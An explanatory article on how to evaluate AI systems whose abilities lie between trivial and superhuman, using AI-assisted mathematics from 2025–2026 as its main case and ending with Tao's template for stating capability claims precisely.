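# Evaluating AI capabilities between trivial and superhuman

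## What lies between a trivial and a superhuman system

In artificial intelligence (AI), a capability is a task that a system can do to a stated standard, such as translating a letter, finding the fault in a program or adding up a column of figures. In a capability evaluation, an evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, marks the results against the standard and counts the successes. AI developers run these evaluations before they release a product, and governments and universities run their own.

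A system is trivial at a task if it saves its user no effort, and superhuman if it reliably outperforms the best people. It has intermediate capability if it performs a defined task well enough to be useful under stated conditions but does not reliably exceed the best humans. For example, a translation program has intermediate capability if a translator can correct its drafts in half the time a fresh translation would take.

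Most of these systems are language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue a passage plausibly. Their developers then train them further to answer questions and solve problems.

### Tasks, standards and success rates

An evaluator has to settle the task, the standard and the method of counting before a result can be interpreted. Suppose a firm wants fifty business letters translated from English into French. One standard might be that a bilingual reader finds no change of meaning. A stricter one would be that the firm could send the letter without editing it. Forty-five of the translations might meet the first standard and only twenty the second. The firm needs the second figure if it hopes to do without translators, but can work with the first if it wants first drafts for its translators.

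The success rate can be the share of attempts that meet the standard or the share of tasks, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a system has probability *p* of solving each task on any attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.2 and ten attempts per task, the system's success rate is about 20% if an evaluator counts attempts and about 89% if the evaluator counts tasks solved at least once.

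Assuming that attempts are independent is optimistic, though. If the system always solves one problem in five and never solves the other four, its success rate per attempt is again 20%, and even a thousand attempts at each problem won't raise its rate per task above 20%. Repetition also helps only where a person or program can tell the good attempt from the bad ones.

Much of this repetition happens out of the user's sight in the harness, the software that prompts a model, gives it tools such as a calculator or a search engine, runs repeated attempts and selects an answer. An evaluation therefore measures a model and a harness together. The same model in a different harness may get a different score and cost a different amount to run.

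### Better than which humans

Calling a system "better than humans" doesn't specify which humans. A pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone, but a translation program may beat a tourist with a phrase book, match a competent office translator on routine letters and fall well short of a good translator of poetry. The human's working conditions also matter, because an expert with a week and a library is harder to beat than the same expert with an hour and a pencil.

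In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call "human-level intelligence" a shifting, vague and arguably unprincipled standard. It shifts because people revise it once machines meet it, as they did when chess programs mastered a game once considered a summit of human intellect. It is vague because there is no agreed way to weigh one set of strengths and weaknesses against another. It may be unprincipled because the human mix of strengths and weaknesses is a product of our evolutionary history, which gives no reason to measure every other mind against it.

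Even the top tier is hard to define by comparison with humans. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes tiers in which four scholars at its San Diego campus reserve "superhuman" for revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. A few humans have made such breakthroughs. An evaluator can make a comparison with humans usable by naming the group, the task and the conditions.

### Proofs, proof assistants and three capabilities

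Mathematics has unusually firm standards of success because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof. A proof derives a statement from accepted assumptions, called axioms, by steps that the rules of logic permit. One example is the proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. An odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so two odd numbers have the form 2*j* + 1 and 2*k* + 1. Their sum is 2*j* + 2*k* + 2, or 2(*j* + *k* + 1), which is twice a whole number and therefore even. This proves the claim for every pair of odd numbers, which checking examples could not do.

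Published proofs are far longer and omit many steps that the author expects a specialist to supply. In principle, a doubter can insist on seeing every step. Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that, in practice, both minor and major mistakes are common in the literature, papers in some fields routinely exceed a hundred pages, and readers rely on a trained sense of whether an argument "smells" right before they check it line by line.

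A proof assistant is a program that checks every logical step of a proof written in its own formal language. The one that comes up most often in connection with AI is Lean. In Lean the statement about odd numbers looks like this:

`theorem odd_add_odd (m n : ℤ) (hm : Odd m) (hn : Odd n) : Even (m + n)`

This means that if the whole numbers *m* and *n* are both odd, *m* + *n* is even. The user then writes the proof in the same language, and Lean rejects any step that does not follow. Kevin Hartnett, who has written a book on Lean, points out that this lets mathematicians break a problem into small pieces, solve them one at a time and put them back together, confident that each piece is correct.

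Lean's guarantee covers only the formal statement. Klowden and Tao illustrate the gap with Fermat's last theorem, that no natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians who state it this way take the natural numbers to start at 1. If someone enters the theorem into a proof assistant where the natural numbers start at 0, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and the program will correctly certify that the "theorem" is false. A person still has to compare the formal statement with the intended one.

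Verification is one of three capabilities that show the middle of the range particularly well. It means deciding whether a piece of work, such as a proof, a program or a calculation, is correct. Diners do it when they check that a restaurant bill lists the right dishes and adds up.

Formalisation means translating definitions, statements and proofs from ordinary mathematical prose into a proof assistant's language. It requires settling details that prose can leave open, just as someone programming a ticket machine to let children travel free must decide whether a fifteen-year-old counts as a child. Klowden and Tao estimate that formalising a proof by hand typically takes five to ten times as long as writing the ordinary proof, so even a partly reliable system could save a good deal of work.

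In routine calculation, the method is known and the difficulty lies in carrying out many steps without error. An example is a monthly repayment table for a twenty-five-year mortgage. Each of the 300 lines is easy to calculate, but an error in the fourth makes the 296 that follow wrong.

### Uneven performance

AI systems are often strong on some tasks and weak on others that look equally hard, or easier, to a human. Many writers call this uneven performance jaggedness. A person who can follow a hard proof can nearly always do simple arithmetic, but the same cannot be assumed of a machine. Klowden and Tao describe systems that answer complex problems more accurately than human experts but also make errors such as asserting that all odd numbers are prime, a kind of mistake that mathematics students stop making early in their training.

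Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect such patterns. Language models differ from people in their architecture, history and the way they acquire skills, so there is little reason for their strengths to cluster as human strengths do. A person's high score on an intelligence test may go along with other abilities, and one test can substitute for many, but a language model's high score is evidence of little beyond its ability to solve test puzzles.

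This is also why no single point on a line from trivial to superhuman describes a system. Suppose one system succeeds on 90% of checking tasks, 40% of formalisation tasks and 99% of calculations, and another on 60%, 80% and 70%. A plain average puts the first ahead, by 76 to 70, but if formalisation counts double, the second leads by about 73 to 67. The results give no reason to prefer either weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that any formula for combining many abilities into one score has an alternative that is about as plausible and gives a very different score. They conclude that neither one bizarre failure, cited by sceptics, nor one brilliant result, cited by enthusiasts, can show whether a system has general ability.

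It still makes sense to speak of progress, because a system that does better than another on every task ranks above it however the tasks are weighted. Systems can also be ranked by their success rates on a single defined task with a fixed standard. "Intermediate" can therefore sensibly describe a system's checking or calculating, but it is a poor description of the system as a whole.

### Artificial general cleverness

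In December 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao proposed the name "artificial general cleverness" for technology with this profile, which he described as the ability to solve broad classes of complex problems by somewhat ad hoc means. He doubted that current tools could reach genuine "artificial general intelligence", the usual term for a machine about as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks, but he thought this weaker and still valuable ability was becoming real. The ad hoc means may be random, fallible or reliant on brute computing force, and they may be impossible to interpret or else traceable to similar tricks in the training data. Even so, they can succeed at a useful rate on a widening range of tasks, especially when strict verification filters out the failures. Tao wrote that cleverness and intelligence, which tend to go together in humans, are much less closely linked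 in AI tools.

In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's March 2026 interview *Terence Tao*, Tao compared AI tools to machines that can jump two metres into the air, higher than any human, in a dark mountain range full of walls of unknown height. Some jumps go in the wrong direction, and some clear a low wall that nobody had climbed. In systematic trials on open problems, he said, the success rate on any given problem was perhaps 1 or 2%, and the tools made up for it by trying a great many problems. Two mathematicians working together test an idea, see how it fails and build on the part that survives. The tools he had used could not build on a partial success in this way, and they retained nothing from one session to the next.

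Others think descriptions of this kind understate what the systems do. The four San Diego scholars, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued in a comment for *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. They were not responding to Tao, but their argument bears directly on his. According to Johnson, they argue that all humans make mistakes, lack competence in some areas and remember things that never happened, yet nobody concludes that humans lack general intelligence. On this view, asking more of a machine confuses general intelligence with superintelligence.

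Patel put a different objection to Tao himself, arguing that once a system reaches a certain level, copies of it can work through every problem at that level. No human expert can do this, so even middling ability can be applied unusually widely. Tao agreed, and said that AI tools excel at breadth while human experts excel at depth.

The dispute is partly about terminology. Tao's label combines a view of how the systems work with a description of how well they perform, and the San Diego argument mainly disputes the first. An evaluator can leave that question open, because a success rate is the same whether one attributes it to cleverness or to intelligence. The label also doesn't limit what the systems can achieve, so someone who fully accepted it could still expect a fallible generator with a strict checker to settle famous problems. Forecasts from the same period were more restrictive. In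 March 2026, Klowden and Tao still considered deep conjectures out of reach of a fully autonomous system, a judgement that has been overtaken by the results AI developers announced that September and October.

### The strongest systems in late 2026

The human level to which these systems are compared has risen quickly. *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (Nicholson, 2026), a page published by the AI developer OpenAI, reports that in September 2024 Tao compared work with one of the company's models to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". By March 2026 Tao was calling current models ready for serious use in his field. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 2 December 2026, describes the leading systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. It adds that a few years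 earlier people had mocked such models because they could not multiply consistently.

The most prominent case dates from 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI developer Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, Anthropic's model. According to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. The proof is written in Lean code, and James Maynard of the University of Oxford said he was 98 or 99% certain that it was correct. The LessWrong post treats the matter as settled, but *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics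 and AI, headed its report "A claimed proof". When the Hindustan Times article appeared, nobody outside the team had reported checking that the formal statement at the top of the file correctly states the Riemann hypothesis.

The same systems are much weaker at explaining their results. In August 2026, Tao's *Mathematics in the Age of AI* found that their spelling, grammar and formatting were close to flawless, but that their proofs often dwelt on trivial points and hurried past, or even obscured, the new idea. Mathematicians who met in London on 29 October similarly complained that AI companies had flooded the field with papers that the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* called "almost impenetrable to human minds". According to the Hindustan Times' article on the Riemann proof, even Alpöge admitted that he had yet to master what Claude contributed, and warned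 readers that his account of it "might make zero sense".

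## Why public judgement swings between dismissal and overrating

People often place the same AI system at opposite ends of the range from trivial to superhuman. In The Atlantic in February 2026, Tao noted two opposed crowds in the AI debate. Two episodes from mathematics show how such crowds form. In October 2025 an AI company greatly exaggerated what its system had done, and commentators then gave the system far too little credit. Between June and September 2026 mathematicians warned against hype and objected to AI companies' conduct, and some reporters thought they were denying that the systems worked.

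### The Erdős problems, October 2025

The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand unproved conjectures. Some are central questions about numbers and arrangements, while others are curiosities that few people have worked on. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them and marks each as open or solved. "Open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution, and a solution to an obscure problem can go unnoticed in a journal for decades.

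One evening that October, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University came across problem 339, which looked too easy to still be open. With such problems, he had usually found a forgotten solution through Google. This time he asked ChatGPT, and "it just told me there was a reference", he recalled in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then found existing solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

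The claim became stronger as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". GPT-5 had looked the solutions up, but Weil's change from "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" meant that "found" could only be read as "worked out". Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he personally had not known about.

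The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, head of the rival developer Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and that Yann LeCun of Meta joked that OpenAI's researchers had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted his post. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column on 22 October, *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had merely scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own, and that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines looked "ever fuzzier".

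This was inaccurate too. In the case Sawhney described, ChatGPT attributed the answer to an existing paper, but Weil presented the results as new. Sawhney had asked for references, so the episode was poor evidence about whether GPT-5 could prove anything itself.

Few people in the argument paid much attention to the literature search, although it was useful. Ordinary search engines depend heavily on the words in a query, and an old paper may use different terms and never mention Erdős. Google's Gemini later found an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose author had unknowingly settled problem 1089. Scientific American reported that by February 2026 AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature search. In at least two cases, a model had also produced an original, valid proof with little human help.

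*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester et al., 2025) gave a more measured account a month after the row. Seven of its fourteen authors, including Weil, worked at OpenAI and so had an interest in the outcome, but the paper reported failures as well as successes. It called GPT-5 "often uniquely effective" at literature search, but warned that the model could make mistakes confidently and defend them strongly.

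One of their experiments shows what the model could prove at the time. Gradient descent is a standard way to find the lowest point of a function *f* by taking repeated steps downhill, *x*ₙ₊₁ = *x*ₙ − η∇*f*(*x*ₙ), where ∇*f* is the slope and η sets the length of the step. Suppose *f* is bowl-shaped and its slope changes at a rate of at most *L*. Researchers had asked in a recent paper which values of η guarantee that each step lowers *f* by no more than the step before it. In the first version, they proved that this holds for η up to 1/*L* and can fail above 1.75/*L*. In the second version, they proved that it holds up to 1.75/*L*.

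Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for an improvement. After about 17 minutes it produced a proof for η up to 1.5/*L*, which Bubeck checked and found correct. The proof closed two thirds of the gap to the human authors' result. Bubeck estimated that some experts could have done the same in hours and that most would have needed a few days. This is a single trial, but it is a good example of intermediate capability, which neither Weil's post nor the jokes about it would have led anyone to expect.

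### The Leiden Declaration

On 2 June 2026 Jarod Alper, Michael Barany, Alain Chavarri Villarello and thirteen colleagues published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). It grew out of a conference at Leiden University the previous September, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The Malaysian newspaper The Star headlined its report *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026). Futurism called the declaration perhaps the strongest public rebuke yet and said it cast doubt on claims of a revolution in the field.

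A two-sentence recommendation to policymakers, headed "Don't believe the hype", warns that technology companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do. It advises governments to consult experts, including mathematicians, instead of relying on press releases. Elsewhere in the text, the authors allow that AI "may already have initiated a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics, and they urge their colleagues to stay informed about what the tools can do.

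Only one of the five threats they list is mainly about unreliable output. They write that current systems produce plausible but incorrect arguments that are hard to tell from real proofs. The other four concern credit for earlier work, distorted incentives, publication by press release, and companies' influence over which questions mathematicians pursue. The last would hardly be a worry if the tools could not answer research questions, because nobody would then choose questions to suit them. One of them, Harris (2026), complained in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that industry publicity gave a distorted image of the "purposes and priorities" of mathematics, which is a different complaint from saying that it exaggerated results.

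The headline therefore reflected one passage but was misleading about the whole. A company has the same incentive to boast whether its product is good or bad, so the warning is a reason to check claims, not to assume they are false. OpenAI had just made a large claim that held up. Erdős had conjectured that the number of pairs among *n* points in a plane that can lie exactly one unit apart grows only marginally faster than *n*, and in May one of OpenAI's models disproved this. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), nine mathematicians verified and explained the argument, and many thought it worthy of a top journal.

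### The Navier–Stokes announcement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a fluid of constant density they read

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = ν∇²*u* − ∇*p* + *f*,  ∇·*u* = 0.

Here *u* is the fluid's velocity at each point, *p* its pressure, ν its viscosity (its resistance to flowing) and *f* any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side is what causes it. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. The open question was whether a motion that starts smoothly always stays smooth or speeds can grow without bound in finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity or blow-up.

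In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The official description lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them qualifies for the prize. In statements A and B, the motion always stays smooth without an outside force, while in C and D it can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the problem on 8 September 2026, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. In the solution, a fluid that starts at rest spirals inwards under a smooth force, stretching into an ever thinner and faster vortex, while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model worked on the problem at once, exchanging messages and running code. They reached the proof about 88 hours after the first copies started. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI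 model, took another 17 hours to formalise and check it in Lean.

The result fits the official wording of the prize problem, so OpenAI had grounds for saying that it had resolved it. But the result leaves open whether a fluid can blow up with no outside force, a limitation Liu stresses. Liu also notes that critics disputed whether the Lean statement faithfully captured the informal one. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported two weeks later that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct.

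The argument over credit soon drew attention away from these distinctions. The night before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had released drafts of three closely related results, which he and Alpöge of Anthropic had obtained with the help of a language model. OpenAI had begun its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem*, Buckmaster said that Bubeck had offered to let him write the paper announcing the full result, but without Alpöge as a co-author. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI denied having seen the pair's unpublished work, though it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of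 its products had helped improve its models.

Even Buckmaster, who had the strongest personal reason to belittle the result, did not deny what AI had achieved. He compared the moment to 1997, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov.

### What the Fields medallists disputed

Three days after the announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a joint declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They acknowledged in the first sentence that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". They objected to the companies using such problems as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems.

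The medallists argued that famous problems serve as landmarks. In the past, solving one was a reliable sign of a new idea, which others then simplified, taught and put into textbooks. If companies produce answers faster than anyone can understand them, the problems disappear and the ideas may never spread. The medallists also worried about students, because supervisors often choose problems to develop a student's skills as well as to get the answer.

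The Navier–Stokes proof gave some support to this worry. James Maynard, one of the signatories, told NPR that it had so far been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the 166-page manuscript. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting. They were criticizing the manuscript as it stood that September, so the words "so far" in the headline are important.

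In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) went further and denied that AI had solved the problem. They distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check step by step, from an intelligible one, which shows people why the statement is true and gives them ideas to use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormously complicated one without grasping its main ideas. In their view, a solution needs both, and it was still unclear whether OpenAI's answer was intelligible.

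It is reasonable to distinguish a correct proof from a proof that specialists can learn from. The system had met the first standard but not yet the second. Its success on the first is easy to overlook when a mathematician cares more about the second.

### Generalising from a single answer

The errors in these episodes follow familiar patterns in human judgement. People often use a machine's success or failure on one task to predict how it will do on others, as they would with a colleague.

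Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied these inferences by telling participants whether a respondent had answered one question correctly and asking how that changed their expectations for another. From about 19,000 such judgements across 79 tasks, they found that people generalise in consistent and predictable ways. They then compared these expectations with how language models performed. When mistakes would have serious consequences, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people would choose to give them. This is because people see a weak model fail often enough to keep it away from risky questions, but come to trust a stronger model that answers some questions correctly and then gets others wrong.

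One answer may reveal little about a model's ability, as an experiment that the physicist Alex Lupsasca contributed to a paper by Bubeck and colleagues shows. He asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, meaning the transformations that turn one solution into another. After five minutes the model wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. In a new session, Lupsasca first asked about a simpler version of the problem without a black hole, and the model answered correctly. He then repeated the original question in that session, and after 18 minutes the model gave the right symmetries, which he had only recently worked out himself.

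Someone who saw only one attempt could have dismissed the model if it was the first, or taken it for a first-rate physicist if it was the last. The 2025 dispute over Apple's paper *The Illusion of Thinking* was also about how much to infer from failures on a few puzzles.

### Reactions to a machine's mistakes

People also tend to judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, with a bonus for accuracy. One task was to predict how well applicants to a business school would do there. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts and err were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had also seen it outperform the human and stood to earn more by choosing it.

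Other researchers have found excessive trust. In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then gave them advice. Participants moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two results can be reconciled because participants in the second set of experiments generally had no record of the algorithm's mistakes, and a person can trust a machine too much before seeing it err and too little afterwards.

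However, people sometimes overtrust a machine even after seeing it make errors. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead 26 people to a meeting room and then filled the building with artificial smoke. All 26 followed the robot when the alarm sounded, although half had just watched it guide them badly. Urgency and the lack of an obvious alternative may have mattered more than the robot's earlier performance.

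These experiments concern individuals choosing whether to rely on a particular machine, so applying them to public opinion takes some guesswork. In October 2025, the misleading claim came from Weil, not GPT-5, yet people directed some of their ridicule at the model.

### Standards that move

People have long made Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point that the standard for intelligence gets revised once machines meet it. In *Machines Who Think* (2004 edition), a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck describes a chorus of critics who said that each new achievement was not thinking.

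Mathematics has gone through several such revisions quickly. After AI models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, attention moved to research problems. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro proved several Erdős conjectures, which, according to Liu, mathematicians generally regarded as among the easier open problems. By September, De Toffoli and Duede were asking whether a proof of a Millennium Prize statement counted as a solution.

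Some of these revisions were justified. Liu points out that every competition problem has a solution, comes from a fixed syllabus and resembles many past problems. A research problem may have no solution, or may need a method nobody has invented. Success in competitions was therefore always weak evidence of success in research. De Toffoli and Duede also did not invent their demand for understanding after the event. They cite a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston, and the Clay Institute explains that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

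The best protection against moving standards is to name the test in advance. The Riemann hypothesis comes close to being such a test. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades. He called its proof the result most often named beforehand as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. He argued that earlier results might have involved famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, but that this explanation was much less plausible for a problem chosen in advance.

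### Announced successes and missing failures

Companies announce the problems their systems solve and seldom list those the systems fail to solve. Scientific journals have the same distortion, which Rosenthal (1979) named the "file drawer problem" after the place where researchers leave studies that found no effect.

Reporting only the successes can make a low success rate look like mastery. Liu reports that Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700. "AI solves four open problems" and "AI fails on more than 99% of open problems" would both be accurate headlines. Four new theorems are still worth having if checking the system's answers takes little work.

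It is similarly hard to calculate a success rate for OpenAI's effort in September. The company set its agents to work on all six open Millennium Prize Problems and a few others, then moved most of its resources to Navier–Stokes once that looked the most promising. One out of six would not be a fair measure, because the other five Millennium problems did not get the same effort. OpenAI was more informative in October, when it released 722 manuscripts and said it had attempted about 4,000 problems.

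Selective sharing also favours dismissal. People pass on absurd mistakes because they are more entertaining than competent literature searches. The October jokes reached far more people than the list of papers Sawhney and Sellke had found.

### Whether a claim is true and whether it is welcome

People tend to doubt claims whose consequences they dislike and believe claims they stand to gain from. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) demonstrated this with 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty. All the participants, who were students, read about the same two studies, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing, and afterwards the two sides reported being further apart than before.

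Reporting on AI in mathematics can lead readers to confuse what a system can do with how its maker behaves. The truth of OpenAI's theorem, for example, does not depend on how the company treated Buckmaster. The 25 Fields medallists who have criticised AI companies object that AI uses up landmark problems, which it can do only by solving them. A reader who learns only that they criticised the companies may conclude that the results are poor. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by treating a correct proof as an answer to complaints about credit or students.

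Liu, a mathematician at Stanford who builds AI systems, describes eight attitudes among colleagues, ranging from thinking human mathematics is already obsolete to expecting AI to stop improving soon. One group accepts that the systems keep improving and looks for work they still do badly, such as explaining results and building theories. Mathematicians who agree about what a system does can therefore still disagree about how to respond to it.

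### What each side got right

Sceptics have good reason to distrust first reports. In January 2026 Erdős problem 397, supposedly open, turned out to have appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. In July Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a famous statement in algebra, in three or more dimensions. Others verified the counterexample within a day, but it leaves open the two-dimensional case, which experts care about most. When OpenAI published ten results in August, researchers in the field said key ideas might have come from their own unpublished work. Liu reports all three cases but considers AI already very good at solving problems.

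AI systems often gave confident answers that were nonsense. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran a challenge called First Proof, in which anyone could use an AI system to attempt ten problems from the mathematicians' unpublished research. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto looked over many of the early entries and told Scientific American that the models were "generating a huge amount of garbage". The best systems still did well. Experts later judged about five of the ten proofs from OpenAI's model correct, and most assessors accepted six from another system, Aletheia.

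The sceptics' forecasts held up less well than their warnings. The same Scientific American article described AI as "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math" about three months before the unit-distance result. As late as August, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), described AI models as "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", though it acknowledged their stunning results. Within weeks, that was a poor description of problem solving, though it may still be true of mathematicians' work as a whole.

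Specialists in forecasting have made the same error. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and from forecasters with accurate track records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It based this on recent benchmark results, so the finding is stronger for test performance than for usefulness at work. People can also overestimate how useful AI is. In a 2025 trial, programmers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

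Enthusiasts were right to consider where AI capabilities were heading. Bubeck and colleagues described their November 2025 mathematical results as "modest in scope but profound in implication", given the rate of progress. This sounded like advertising, and several of the authors worked for the company selling the model. Ten months later, an OpenAI system had proved a Millennium Prize statement. In November 2026, independent mathematicians ran Alpöge's Riemann proof through several Lean checkers and found every step valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Yudkowsky claimed that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

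Enthusiasts have weaker evidence when they extend these results to everything else. The Swedish news service Omni reported in *AI-chefen* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was imminent and called building the atomic bomb easy homework by comparison. *Understanding AI* suggests that systems that solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

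AI's success in mathematics is a better guide to what it will soon do in programming than to how well it will plan a wedding. The Leiden Declaration explains that developers can check formal proofs automatically, which gives them an almost unlimited supply of marked exercises for training. They can also check programs automatically by running tests, but nobody can check a wedding plan that way.

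## How to state precisely what a system can do

Two people who disagree about whether AI "can do mathematics" may agree on every fact. One may be thinking of an unreleased model that worked through thousands of problems at its developer's expense, and the other of a chatbot that got a homework question wrong. They have to state their claims in full to find out whether they disagree. Tao offered a form for stating such claims in his August 2026 essay, based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians.

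### Tao's template

Tao's "AI Capability Conjecture" is a template rather than a single claim. It predicts that some AI tools will, at some point soon, be able to do some research-level tasks in some fields of mathematics, at some expense, with some human supervision, at some nontrivial success rate, and to some standard of correctness and quality. Each "some" is a blank, and filling in all of them produces a definite claim.

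A claim needs a date because capabilities change within months. It was true in January 2026 that no AI model had settled a prominent open problem, but it was no longer true in September.

The tool is a model together with its harness. A result from an unreleased model suggests what mathematicians may be able to use next year, not what they can use now. It also matters whether the claim concerns one system or several. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published separately produced proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some easily defined formulas can't be calculated efficiently. If both proofs hold up, they are better evidence about AI tools in general than either would be alone.

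Expense includes computing and the hours people spend checking the results. Supervision can range from a specialist suggesting every step to someone pasting in a problem and leaving the system to work alone. The task may be to prove a small lemma (an intermediate result used in a longer proof) or a famous conjecture, and both count as research. The field matters because a system that is good at finding clever arrangements of points may be poor at subjects where a proof relies on hundreds of pages of theory.

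A success rate has to come with a set of problems as well as a method of counting. Solving 30% of textbook exercises is a much smaller achievement than solving 30% of the open questions on a specialist's list. Quality can mean that a proof is correct, that an expert can follow it, or that a journal would publish it. Tao would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it.

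Tao divides the resulting claims only into weak and strong forms and gives no figures. The middle claim and all the entries in this table are illustrations.

| Blank | Weak claim | Middle claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | by 2035 | by the end of 2027 | today |
| Tool | one system, perhaps unreleased | a named model and harness on public sale | every leading model |
| Expense | up to $1 million a problem | up to $500 a problem | up to $5 a problem |
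| Supervision | a specialist guides each step | a specialist poses the problem and checks the answer | none |
| Task | proving small lemmas | answering a question worth an ordinary research paper | settling any open problem, however famous |
| Field | one | combinatorics and number theory | all |
| Success rate | 1 problem in 1,000, with unlimited attempts | 3 problems in 10, with one attempt each | 95 problems in 100, with one attempt each |
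| Quality | correct after repairs | correct, but in need of rewriting | ready for a journal |

Tao writes that mathematicians can dismiss the current tools and carry on much as before if even the weak forms are false. If the strongest forms are true, mathematicians will find it very hard to keep their current practices, especially if they continue to prize the number of problems solved. The middle claim would give a mathematician reason to try the tool on certain questions and set aside time to read its answers.

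Real claims rarely take all their entries from one column. Three fillings for each of eight blanks give 3⁸, or 6,561, different claims, and most of them are strong in some respects and weak in others. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settled a very famous problem, but only with an enormous amount of computing. A search that turns up a forgotten paper takes almost no computing but proves nothing new, so neither achievement is stronger in every respect.

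### How both sides can be right

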